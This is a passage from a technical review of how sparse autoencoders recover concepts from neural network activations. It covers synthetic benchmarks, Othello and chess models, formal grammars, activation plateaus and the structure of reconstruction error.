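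Chanin could not confirm the gains on language models, where the new encoder seemed to break at the setting that had worked best on synthetic data. With gentler settings, he couldn't distinguish any effect from noise. He suspected that Claude had partly optimised the SAE for the peculiarities of one synthetic dataset, and planned to build a range of datasets with different properties. The noise is also a problem. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used SynthSAEBench to check the metrics that researchers apply to real models.

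### Why two synthetic tests disagree

Some SAE designs look much better on SynthSAEBench than in the test by Korznikov and colleagues, which had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. In that test, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost no features when all were equally frequent, and 7–9% when frequencies had a long tail. On SynthSAEBench, they have MCCs of 0.76 and 0.79, respectively.

One possible reason is that the smaller test packs its features much more tightly. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, offers a rough way to compare them. To recover which $k$ of $N$ known random directions are active, and how strongly, we need a number of dimensions proportional to

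$$k \ln(N/k).$$

The constant of proportionality depends on the method. For the two tests, the formula gives

$$20 \ln\frac{3{,}200}{20} \approx 101, \qquad 34 \ln\frac{16{,}384}{34} \approx 210.$$

The first test has 100 dimensions, about the same as this figure. SynthSAEBench has 768, more than three and a half times its own figure. Telling which features are active should therefore be much easier in SynthSAEBench than in the first test, even though it has five times as many features.

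The ranking of SAE designs may depend on this margin. When the margin is small, many different sparse codes explain an activation almost equally well, so the loss barely distinguishes the true dictionary from wrong ones. A design's success may then depend on how tightly it restricts the codes. This would fit Korznikov and colleagues' suggestion that TopK did well because it allows only a fixed number of latents per input. When the margin is large, an encoder can identify the active features more easily, so hierarchy, correlation and the shortage of latents become the main obstacles. Matryoshka SAEs should then have an advantage because they reduce absorption.

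The tests also differ in other ways, so this explanation is tentative. Korznikov and colleagues' features were independent, and the SAEs had a latent for each of them. Their recovery figures also leave out matches with a cosine below 0.8, whereas the MCC includes weaker matches. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso left TopK out of their comparison, but it had the highest MMCS in the separate comparison on SynthSAEBench mentioned earlier, so its advantage may not be limited to tightly packed features. The formula also assumes the directions are already known. TopK found 99.9% of them in the equal-frequency version of the smaller test, so a small margin doesn't always prevent an SAE from learning the directions.

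### Sixteen settings and a return to sparse coding

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) varied the conditions more systematically. Its synthetic activations had 768 dimensions and an average of 60 active features, which fired independently. The paper combined four feature counts, from 3,072 to 12,288, with four frequency distributions, from equal frequencies to a steep long tail in which the $n$th feature is about $1/n$ as common as the first. Each dictionary had as many latents as features. For these settings, the compressed-sensing formula gives 236 to 319 dimensions, compared with the 768 available, so the margin is smaller than in SynthSAEBench but much larger than in Korznikov and colleagues' test.

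They also proposed a method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), which removes the encoder and returns to sparse coding. For each activation, it runs 30 steps of an iterative solver to find a code with a low L1 norm. It then recalculates the strengths of the chosen latents without the L1 penalty, to undo the shrinkage that penalty causes. Finally, it updates the decoder directions while holding the codes fixed. An extra penalty discourages latents that fire together from having very similar directions.

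The table shows the MCC (the average cosine between learned and true directions after one-to-one matching) for four of the 16 settings.

| Method | 3,072 features, equal frequencies | 6,144 features, equal frequencies | 12,288 features, equal frequencies | 3,072 features, steep long tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| TopK | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| BatchTopK | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
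| Matryoshka | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| ConSDL | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

For 12,288 features, random directions would score about 0.15, so most SAEs are close to chance in that column, while ConSDL recovers the dictionary almost perfectly. Its lowest score in any of the 16 settings was 0.92.

The ranking of the other methods changes from column to column, so a test in only one of these settings could favor almost any of the designs. Matching Pursuit is the best of them with up to 6,144 equally frequent features and the worst when frequencies have a steep long tail. ReLU handles large dictionaries better than TopK but handles unequal frequencies much worse.

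With 3,072 equally frequent features in Choi and colleagues' data, the formula gives 31% of the dimensions, close to SynthSAEBench's 27%, yet Matryoshka has the lowest score in the column. The margin alone therefore doesn't explain Matryoshka's lead on SynthSAEBench. A more likely reason is SynthSAEBench's hierarchy, which Choi and colleagues' data lack. Without a hierarchy, there is no absorption for Matryoshka training to prevent, so it brings only its disadvantage, hedging.

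The results also show that Matching Pursuit's step-by-step search doesn't inevitably overfit, even with stronger interference than in SynthSAEBench. With a moderate long tail similar to SynthSAEBench's, it scored 0.93 or 0.94 for dictionaries of up to 6,144 features, although interference was stronger because 60 features were active instead of 34. The shortage of latents or the hierarchy therefore probably contributed to its failure on SynthSAEBench as well. ConSDL's success is further evidence that a powerful way of computing codes can help recovery, although Choi and colleagues did not test ConSDL with fewer latents than features.

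Why the SAEs failed on the largest dictionaries is less clear. TopK had found almost all the directions in Korznikov and colleagues' more tightly packed data, so packing can't be the whole reason. Choi and colleagues trained on one million activations, each used five times, and thought this made undertraining unlikely. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 200 million activations for a dictionary a third as large. ConSDL's result proves that the data contained enough information, but the SAEs may still have been undertrained.

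Part of the problem was the one-pass encoder. Choi and colleagues kept the decoders of trained SAEs fixed and replaced the encoders' codes with codes from an iterative solver. For the ReLU SAE with 3,072 equally frequent features, the average correlation between learned and true strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98. For the TopK SAE with 12,288 features, it stayed at 0.02. Better codes help only if the decoder's directions are roughly right, so ConSDL uses the solver throughout training.

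### Whether the gains held on real activations

Choi and colleagues then trained the same methods on two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. The true directions were unknown, so they measured how well dictionaries from different random seeds agreed. ConSDL's decoder directions had an average agreement of 0.84, about 18% higher than the average SAE's but only 1.9% higher than that of the best competing method for each model. The agreement between codes was 0.78, 13.3% higher than the best competitor's. These gains are much smaller than the difference between 0.98 and 0.37 in the hardest equal-frequency setting.

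Agreement between seeds is also an imperfect substitute for recovery. Across the synthetic settings, the two had a correlation of 0.90 for directions, which supports using agreement to estimate recovery. But Matching Pursuit was a serious exception with the steepest long tail, where its dictionaries agreed with each other at about 0.6 and matched the true directions at only about 0.2. On real activations, Matching Pursuit came closest to ConSDL in agreement between directions, averaging 0.82. Because two runs can make the same mistakes, a high score doesn't prove that either method found a model's concepts. ConSDL's higher agreement between codes is more persuasive, because Matching Pursuit averaged only 0.49 on that measure.

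ConSDL's more reproducible latents were not clearly better at detecting concepts that people had labelled. In a test that predicted each label from the best one or five latents, ConSDL was the best method on CLIP with one latent, but it did worse than most of the SAEs on DINOv2 with five. On the language models, it performed about as well as the others.

The same test only partly supports SynthSAEBench's prediction that Matching Pursuit should fail. Matching Pursuit was the worst method on both language models, but the best on both vision models when five latents were available. Labels are only an indirect measure of recovery, so this doesn't refute the lower-bound argument. But it suggests that a poor score on SynthSAEBench, whose settings were chosen with language models in mind, may not predict how well a design works on images.

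## Trained networks whose concepts are known

When activations come from a trained network, a poor score no longer shows that the method failed, because the network may not encode the concepts on the experimenter's list. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a search for a grammatical distinction might also find nothing because of the choice of activations, the constraints on the dictionary, its training data, or the encoding procedure.

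The board game Othello shows how scoring latents against the wrong list of concepts can mislead. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing them on a board of 64 squares. Suppose an SAE has a latent that fires exactly when the disc on a certain square belongs to the player about to move, and the experimenter scores it as a detector of black discs. If both colours are equally common there, half of the latent's firings are on black discs, and it fires on half of the black discs. Its F1 is therefore 0.5, even though it perfectly detects whether the disc belongs to the player about to move.

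*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello as a test because the game has simple rules but far too many possible move sequences to memorise. It extracted the board from the network with a nonlinear probe. Later work succeeded with linear probes, and found that the network represents discs relative to the player whose turn it is. If a linear probe is trained to find a disc's colour instead of its owner, its results don't necessarily reveal the mistake. Suppose the network stores ownership and whose turn it is along two directions. A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is Black, or if it belongs to the opponent and White is to move. No straight line in the plane of these two directions can separate those two cases from the two in which the disc is white, so a linear probe for "black" fails.

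Even a successful probe doesn't prove that the list of concepts is right. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier tests by Vafa and colleagues on an Othello network trained on championship games. The network predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board, so it must have been using something besides the position of the discs.

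### Formal grammars

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained two-layer transformers on three artificial languages. The first consists of matched brackets of two types. The second, Expr, consists of arithmetic expressions that put the operator first, such as "add 3 5". The third is a fragment of English with six parts of speech and ten words for each. The networks had learned the rules in some form, since more than 99% of the strings they generated were valid.

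The researchers trained SAEs on the output of the first layer and searched by hand for meaningful latents. For Expr, they expected the network to keep a count of how many more expressions the string needs. The count starts at 1, an operator with two arguments raises it by 1, and a digit lowers it by 1, so it is 1 again after "add 3". One latent fired almost exactly when the count was 1. The table shows how strongly some of the latents correlated with the concepts they seemed to track.

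| Language | Concept | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Expr | One more expression needed | 0.97 |
| English | Adverb | 0.999 |
| English | Adjective | 0.985 |
| English | Verb | 0.96 |
| English | Conjunction | 0.93 |
| Brackets | At least 11 brackets open | 0.92 |

These results depended heavily on the training settings. To test the reconstructions, the researchers passed them to the network's second layer and counted how many of the generated strings were valid. On Expr, TopK SAEs averaged 99.9% valid strings without normalisation, but zero when both the input and the reconstruction were normalised. SAEs with an L1 penalty averaged 33% at best on Expr and about 1% on English.

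Trained networks also allow interventions, which are impossible with purely synthetic activations because no later layers compute an output from them. Menon and colleagues set the Expr latent to zero, its maximum and minus its maximum, then let the network finish incomplete strings. If the network relied on this latent, it should have misjudged how many expressions were missing, but in their examples it always supplied the right number. Changing the adjective latent had essentially no effect on the mix of parts of speech or how many sentences were grammatical.

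They conclude that these latents correlate with the concepts but don't cause the network's behaviour. Redundancy is another possible explanation. For example, if other latents respond to individual adjectives, the second layer can still recognise an adjective when only the general latent changes. The experiment therefore shows only that changing the general latent alone doesn't control the network's behaviour. The network may still use the concept.

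To encourage latents with predictable effects, they added a term to the SAE's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}} = \big\|\,g(\lambda z_1 + (1-\lambda) z_2) - \big(\lambda\, g(z_1) + (1-\lambda)\, g(z_2)\big)\big\|^2$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the codes of two tokens from the same string, $g$ computes the network's output from a code, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The term is zero if mixing two codes mixes the outputs in the same proportion. With this term, raising the adjective latent made the network produce more nouns, the only words that can follow adjectives in this grammar. But when the effect was large, far fewer sentences were grammatical.

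The method also found only some of the concepts. It produced latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, whose possible successors don't depend on the rest of the sentence, but nothing useful in the other two languages. Menon and colleagues attribute this to the new term, which favours concepts with a nearly linear effect on the output. Their remedy therefore relies on an assumption about the form concepts take, as an SAE's encoder does.

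In 2025, Hindupur and colleagues used the same English grammar to test whether their findings on Gaussian clusters hold for a trained network. They fitted four SAE designs to the activations between the layers of a two-layer transformer, where the parts of speech formed visible clusters. SpaDE's best latents reached an F1 of 1. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower, and their scores peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech. In every design except SpaDE, some latents fired together across different parts of speech.

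The grammar results match the toy closely on dimension, since TopK again needed a different $k$ for each concept. The match is weaker for separability. The experimenters deliberately placed some of the toy clusters where no flat boundary could isolate them, but training may not have done this to the parts of speech. The grammar has only 60 words, each with one part of speech, and the networks of Menon and colleagues had 128 dimensions. With fewer words than dimensions, the word vectors are normally linearly independent, so a flat boundary can separate any group of them from the rest. Context could blur these groups, but the adverb latent's correlation of 0.999 suggests that it blurs at least one of them very little. The lower scores may therefore reflect training more than the shape of the boundary.

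Like the clusters, the grammar gives each activation exactly one labelled concept, so the experiment doesn't test SAEs on labelled concepts that occur together.

### Chess and Othello

Board games avoid that limitation because a position contains many pieces at once. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studies two transformers, one trained on 20 million random Othello games and the other on 16 million human chess games. Both networks receive only lists of moves, not the board, and have activations with 512 entries. The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game.

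The main list of concepts had one entry for each type of piece on each square, such as "knight on f3", which gave 768 concepts for chess and 128 for Othello. All the activations came from just before White's move, so that "white" and "belongs to the player to move" meant the same thing.

They scored the SAEs in two ways. *Coverage* takes each concept $g$ in the list $\mathcal{G}$, finds the latent that detects it best, and averages the F1 scores:

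$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_j F_1(z_j;\, g)$$

A latent counts as active if it exceeds a fraction of its maximum value, and the researchers choose the fraction that gives the best score. *Board reconstruction* allows several latents to share a concept. On 1,000 games, they find all the latents that indicate a concept with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predict that the concept is present whenever any of those latents is active, and compute the F1 for the whole board.

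| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs preserved most of the information about the board but usually did not give each concept its own latent. Suppose four latents each fire on a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3, and never elsewhere. Together they detect the knight perfectly, but each has a recall of 0.25, so the best F1 for a single latent is only 0.4. Karvonen and colleagues found latents for common configurations of pieces, which would have this effect.

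The probes show that the networks encode nearly all of these concepts in a linearly readable form, so a lack of such encoding can't explain the low coverage. They don't show that the networks represent the board one square at a time. If a network represents common configurations instead, an SAE that finds them has correctly recovered its concepts, and the fault lies in the list. This possibility explains the gap in reconstruction less well, because features for configurations count toward that measure if they are precise enough. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of concepts may leave out important ones. They also tested chess concepts such as pins and threats, and the scores varied widely across concepts.

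SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on the usual measures, sparsity and how well they preserved the network's predictions, but the larger ones had better coverage and board reconstruction.

Othello positions have many concepts active at once, which limits how far these results transfer to language. After 30 moves there are 34 discs on the board, so a code with one latent per disc needs at least 34 active latents. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that dictionary features in an Othello network were far denser than in language models, and became more active as the board filled up. Othello may also involve little superposition. Even with "empty" as a third state for each square, there are only 192 board concepts, and 512 dimensions can hold them all without overlap.

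Cao and colleagues tested eight SAE designs, including SpaDE, on the same Othello network in 2026, using 8,192 latents in each SAE. The best-scoring SAEs of the eight designs had an average L0 of 219. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated a similar L0 for Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 4.5 times as many dimensions. Among SAEs with an L0 close to 219, board reconstruction scores still ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. Linear probes classified squares with an accuracy of 0.994.

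The main question was whether illegal moves can be detected from activations. Linear probes separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94, which is the probability that a random illegal move scores higher than a random legal one. A detector that used no labels, based on how far the activation moves between turns, reached 0.68. Applying it to the codes of a Gated SAE, which computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, raised the AUROC to about 0.75. Several other designs also beat the raw activations, but SpaDE was not the best.

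This is only weak evidence against SpaDE. The researchers chose each SAE for its L0, not its quality, and five of the eight came from the 2024 study, which used different preprocessing. The detector also uses the whole code, so it doesn't test whether any single latent represents "illegal move". But the result gives no sign that SpaDE's success on grammar extends to a network with many concepts active at once.

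### Dictionaries built from labels

For ordinary language models, researchers can choose a narrow task, use labels to build a dictionary for it, and, if the dictionary works, judge SAEs against it. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) does this for GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

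They described each sentence by three attributes: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John), and which name comes first. The direction for a value such as "indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over sentences with that value, minus the average over all sentences. They then approximate each activation as

$$x \approx \bar{x} + u_{\text{object}} + u_{\text{subject}} + u_{\text{order}}.$$

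An edit changes Mary to Anna by subtracting Mary's direction from the activation and adding Anna's. These edits produced the same prediction as replacing the whole activation in more than 80% of cases. This success justifies the list of attributes, since edits based on a list that didn't match the model's computation would probably have failed.

They trained SAEs on activations from either these sentences or general web text. Their editing test ignores what the latents mean, so that it doesn't penalise an SAE for using other concepts. The test removes or adds a few latents, chosen to bring the activation as close as possible to that of the target sentence. With SAEs trained on the task, editing up to six latents could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. SAEs trained on web text often needed 32 or more edits, and did no better than task-trained SAEs whose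 decoder directions stayed random.

Both kinds of SAE nevertheless had many latents that could be described simply in terms of the attributes. In the task-trained SAEs, keeping only those latents often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them often destroyed much of it. Meaningful latents can therefore affect a model's output as a group, even if editing a single concept remains difficult. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, so better training might narrow the gap.

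Two failures of these SAEs led the researchers to build toy models. In one, at a point in the model where both names affect the output, the SAEs learned latents for many indirect objects but few subjects. The directions for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for subjects. When the researchers removed part of the indirect-object component from the activations, the SAEs learned latents for more subjects, and random toy features with the same lengths gave a similar result. They call this occlusion. It resembles the bias towards frequent concepts, because the error from omitting a concept grows with the square of its strength, so omitting a concept that is 10% stronger adds 21% more error.

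SAEs also split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more latents with no clear meaning. In a toy version with two round clouds of points, an SAE with many randomly initialised latents achieved a lower loss than one with a single correct latent for each cloud, even with unlimited data. The extra latents can reconstruct some of the variation within each cloud, much as extra latents improve the reconstruction of a circle.

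Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, applied a similar approach to six newer models. Their sentences follow the pattern "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs, and their concepts are pairs of a word and a position, such as "actor as subject". They compared TopK SAEs, SAEs trained with labels, and dictionaries calculated from a formula in which every word has one vector $f_i$ and every position one vector $r_i$:

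$$x \approx W\,\text{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

The product $f_i \otimes r_i$ multiplies every entry of the word's vector by every entry of the position's vector, and $W$ maps the result to activation space. The quality score is the probability that a concept's latent is more active on a sentence with the concept than on one without it, so chance is 50%. TopK SAEs scored between 73% and 98%, SAEs trained with labels scored at least 97%, and calculated dictionaries scored at least 95%. On ModernBERT, the TopK SAE explained the most variance of the three, at 98%, but had by far the lowest quality score.

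The formula again leaves open which list of concepts is right. The sentences contain 159 word–position pairs, but only 82 words and three positions, and both descriptions fit. This ambiguity can't explain the lowest TopK score, because a latent for "actor" in any position would rarely fire on a sentence without an actor as subject and would still score above 99%.

### Networks trained to follow a known program

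Another way to reduce uncertainty about the concept list is to make the network use the listed concepts. The tool Tracr converts a program directly into transformer weights, but most of these weights are zero and the concepts don't overlap. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained 86 small transformers to follow known programs, 85 of them from Tracr. The trained weights look much more like those of ordinary networks.

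The training assigns each step of the program to a part of the network, such as an attention head. Suppose a program counts the letter x in a string and then checks whether the count exceeds 3. The researchers run the network on one string, but replace the output of the counting head with its output on another string. Training rewards the network if its answer matches the one the program would give with the other string's count. The researchers also swap the outputs of parts that have no role in the program and penalise any change in the answer. The 16 main networks passed both tests on all their validation data.

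This training guarantees that, on inputs like those in training, the network uses the listed variables and the assigned parts carry them. If an SAE on the counting head found no latent for the count, the experimenter would still know that the network uses the count. But the training doesn't fix how the head encodes the count, so there are no known directions to compare with the SAE's decoder. More importantly, each network performs only one task, which leaves too few concepts for superposition. For this reason, the researchers didn't test SAEs on these networks and instead used them to evaluate methods that look for the important parts of a computation.

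*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark that tests how well concept-recovery methods find variables that matter to a task, across four tasks and five models. The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses supervision to find the part of an activation that carries a variable. SAE latents did no better than individual neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers the follow-up competition, reports large improvements from methods with nonlinear components. These results suggest that a single linear direction often doesn't capture a variable well. But a flexible nonlinear method might construct the variable from other information in the activation, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean it has found the model's own concept.

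### Which toy findings survived

Of the toy-model results, the weak relationship between reconstruction and concept recovery held up best. It appeared in Othello, in chess and in Zhang and McCoy's sentences, even though recovery was measured against labels rather than true directions in all three. The gap between SAEs and supervised methods also remained, in networks where probes had confirmed that the concepts were present. TopK again had difficulty with concepts of unequal dimension in the grammar, but only with concepts that never occur together.

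The rankings of SAE designs did not carry over reliably. SpaDE led on the grammar but not in the Othello test of illegal moves, and Matryoshka SAEs, which did very well on toy hierarchies, had shown no clear advantage on board games. Squares on a board don't form an obvious hierarchy, so this last result is compatible with the explanation from toy models. The claim that flat boundaries cause low scores has not been proven for trained networks.

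These networks don't test the detailed geometry of superposition, because they have too few known concepts or no known directions. Researchers who intervened on them did find that a latent can track a concept almost perfectly and still have no visible effect on the output when it is changed. Synthetic activations could not have revealed this problem.

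## How synthetic activations differ from real ones

Researchers can also test a synthetic activation by building it from known parts, putting it in place of a real one in a trained network and running the remaining layers. If the output behaves as it would with a real activation, the synthetic one has the properties those layers depend on. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* to test an assumption behind much toy data, that an activation is a "bag" of components that can occur in any combination.

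Their experiments build on Stefan Heimersheim's *Interim research report* (2024). A network that computes with overlapping concepts should need to suppress interference, so small disturbances should have little effect on it. In one example from GPT-2 small, rotating a real activation by up to about 40° in a random direction barely changed the model's predictions. This region of low sensitivity is called an activation plateau. Random activations had no plateau. Heimersheim also found that moving a real activation towards another real one changed the output sooner than moving it in a random direction.

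### Moving one activation towards another

For each of 1,000 ten-token prompts, Giglemiani and colleagues moved the last token's activation at layer 1 of GPT-2 small towards a target in 100 steps of length 0.5. They measured how far the final layer's activation had shifted and recorded the step at which this shift grew fastest.

They compared four kinds of target. *Real* targets were activations from other prompts. *Random* targets came from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The other two kinds were sums of SAE latents, based on the latents active in the starting activation:

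- For *baseline* targets, they replaced each latent with one that fires about equally often and kept its value.
- For *structured* targets, they replaced the strongest latent with one of similar frequency, at a cosine similarity of about 0.42 to the original, which is the average between two real activations. They then chose the other latents so that each had the same cosine with the new strongest latent as its predecessor had with the old one.

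The last column of the table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

| Target | Mean step of sharpest change | Standard deviation | Difference from real targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 41.1 | 10.4 | 0 |
| Random | 52.5 | 10.2 | 0.45 |
| Baseline | 49.6 | 13.3 | 0.28 |
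| Structured | 43.5 | 12.8 | 0.11 |

Matching frequencies closed about a quarter of the gap between the means for random and real targets, and matching angles as well closed almost four fifths. The angles matter because the latents in a real activation tend to point in related directions. About 21 latents were active on average, with an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.29, whereas independent random directions would average zero. The strongest latent supplied about 49% of the total latent strength. Choosing replacements independently loses these relationships and puts the sum in a different part of the space.

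Much of the improvement comes simply from placing the target at the right distance. After a move of length $s$ from activation $A$ towards a target $T$ at distance $d$, the result is

$$\left(1-\frac{s}{d}\right)A + \frac{s}{d}\,T.$$

A move of the same length therefore replaces less of the original activation when the target is farther away. To remove this effect, Giglemiani and colleagues repeated the test with steps of 1% of the distance to the target. The sharpest change then came at 52% of the distance for real targets, 56% for structured, 57% for baseline and 65% for random. Together with the earlier step counts, these percentages suggest that baseline targets were typically about 44 units away, and real and structured ones about 40.

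In this version, latents chosen at random gave 55%, slightly closer to the real result than either matched version. The paper concludes that matching frequencies still helped, but these figures don't support that. They show that sums of SAE latents resemble real activations more than normal random vectors do.

The comparison between real and random targets has a further problem, because moving towards any target also subtracts the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, avoided this by using the difference between two unrelated activations as the direction. Differences between real activations then had almost the same effect as differences between random ones with the same covariance. Heimersheim later added a note expressing less confidence in the original result. The problem is less serious for comparing whole activations, but it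 means the earlier change with real targets isn't good evidence that those targets contain the network's own concept directions.

### Why synthetic activations lack plateaus

Giglemiani and colleagues also moved each kind of activation towards a random one and recorded how far it went before the change in the final layer passed a fixed threshold. Real activations could be moved the furthest, followed by structured and random ones, which were about equal, and then baseline ones.

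The network responded to the SAE's reconstructions of real activations almost as it did to the originals. As targets, the reconstructions gave a mean step of 41.5, with a difference from real targets of only 0.02, and they also had plateaus. Because the reconstructions are sums of latents too, using such sums does not explain the synthetic activations' failure. The SAE's dictionary was adequate for this test, so the synthetic activations must have combined its latents wrongly.

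The structured method reproduces the angle between each latent and the strongest one, but not the angles among the other latents or which latents occur together. Giglemiani and colleagues left co-occurrence for later work. It is a plausible cause of the remaining difference between synthetic and real activations, because training exposes a network only to combinations that text produces, so later layers are not trained to respond stably to others.

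Toy data that sum independently chosen features in random directions lack even the relationships that the structured method preserves. SynthSAEBench includes correlations and hierarchy, but its active features all have similar strengths. With 34 active, each typically supplies about 3% of the total, while the strongest latent in GPT-2 supplies 49%. Part of that difference may be due to the layer, since an activation at layer 1 probably still depends mostly on the current token.

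We also can't assume that the angles between GPT-2's SAE latents match the angles between its concepts. Absorption and a low L0 both make an SAE's decoder directions more similar, so some of the average cosine of 0.29 may come from the SAE. The test measures whether later layers respond normally, not how hard an activation is to decompose, so toy data can fail it and still expose a real weakness in an SAE.

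### Plateaus in newer models

Later studies found plateaus in many other models. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) interpolated between activations from 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The output typically stayed close to that of the first prompt, changed abruptly, and then stayed close to that of the second. The change was sharper in larger models and after more training. In untrained models the output changed almost steadily, so the architecture alone doesn't produce plateaus. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

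*Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced the effect through GPT-2 Large. Each layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary between them sharper. The model's MLP blocks process each token separately, and its attention blocks move information between tokens. Fixing the MLP outputs at their average removed the plateaus, while doing the same to the attention outputs had little effect. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) similarly found that disturbances shrink over successive layers, and *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reported that, in lower layers, displaced activations tend to return towards their usual path.

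Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found plateaus in six newer models, including Gemma-2-9B. They also tested whether concept directions have a special status. They took candidate directions from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and moved activations along pairs of these directions in varying proportions. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the amounts of each direction that end the plateau alone, the combinations $(u_1, u_2)$ that end it roughly satisfy

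$$\left(\frac{u_1}{a_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{u_2}{a_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

With $p = 2$, a mixture ends the plateau as easily as a single direction, once we allow for their different sensitivities. With a larger $p$, the mixture has to be larger to end it. The median $p$ was 2.3 for the contrasting prompts and about 2.2 for SAE latents, compared with about 2.0 for random directions. The effect is consistent but small. If $a_1 = a_2$, an even mixture has to be $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large as a single direction to end the plateau, or about 5% larger for $p = 2.3$.

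In a toy denoising network with 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 for the true feature directions. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated those directions to a cosine of about 0.8 with the originals, $p$ fell to between 2.3 and 2.6. The language-model results could therefore come from a stronger effect measured along slightly wrong directions. But the researchers put little weight on the exact values, because the toy network has only two layers and differs from a language model in other ways.

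Plateaus aren't necessarily a sign of superposition. A well-trained model should give similar outputs for similar inputs, however it stores its concepts. Its layers may also push activations back towards a manifold of normal ones. In preliminary experiments, directions chosen to maximise $p$ did not otherwise behave like concepts, so a high $p$ isn't enough to identify a concept.

### The structure of SAE error

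SAE reconstructions preserve plateaus but omit part of each activation. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error seems to level off above zero as SAEs grow. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied this error, $x - \hat{x}$, in 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models.

The error was surprisingly predictable. A linear function of the activation explained 15–72% of the variance in the error vector, and another explained 70–95% of the variance in its squared length. Large SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as small ones. At a fixed L0, the part of the error that no linear function could predict stayed a roughly constant share of the activation's variance as SAEs grew in the middle layers. In other layers, this share fell somewhat.

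Engels and colleagues suggest that the error has three sources:

$$x - \hat{x} = \text{missing features} + \text{dense part} + \text{errors introduced by the SAE}.$$

The dense part of an activation is whatever isn't a sparse sum of directions. A linear function can recover missing features if they occupy different dimensions from the learned ones, so missing features probably account for much of the predictable error. The unpredictable error seems to come mostly from the SAE itself. An SAE trained on the unpredictable error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable error, and its latents were harder to interpret. Yet both kinds of error harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

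Replacing the usual encoder with an iterative solver reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged.

Wes Gurnee had found that SAE errors changed GPT-2's predictions much more than random disturbances of the same size, which suggested that the errors were unusually harmful. Lee and Heimersheim found that most of this difference disappeared when the random disturbances had the same covariance as real activations, although the result varied by layer. Ordinary random directions had been a misleading comparison, as in the hedging test.

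### Toy models of the error

Engels and colleagues tried to reproduce the error pattern with two kinds of synthetic data. One was a standard toy dataset with 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, about 100 of them active at once. They simulated an incomplete SAE by leaving some features out of the reconstruction. The unpredictable share was roughly constant on real activations, but on the toy data it rose and then fell as they left out more features.

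A short calculation explains this. Suppose the features fire independently, their directions cover the space evenly, and the missing ones account for a share $f$ of the variance. The best linear prediction of the missing part is then just $f$ times the activation, measured from its mean, which leaves a share

$$f(1-f)$$

of the total variance unexplained. If a larger SAE reduces $f$ from 30% to 10%, the unpredictable share falls from 21% to 9%. Independent features in random directions therefore can't reproduce the constant share, unless the toy has some further source of error.

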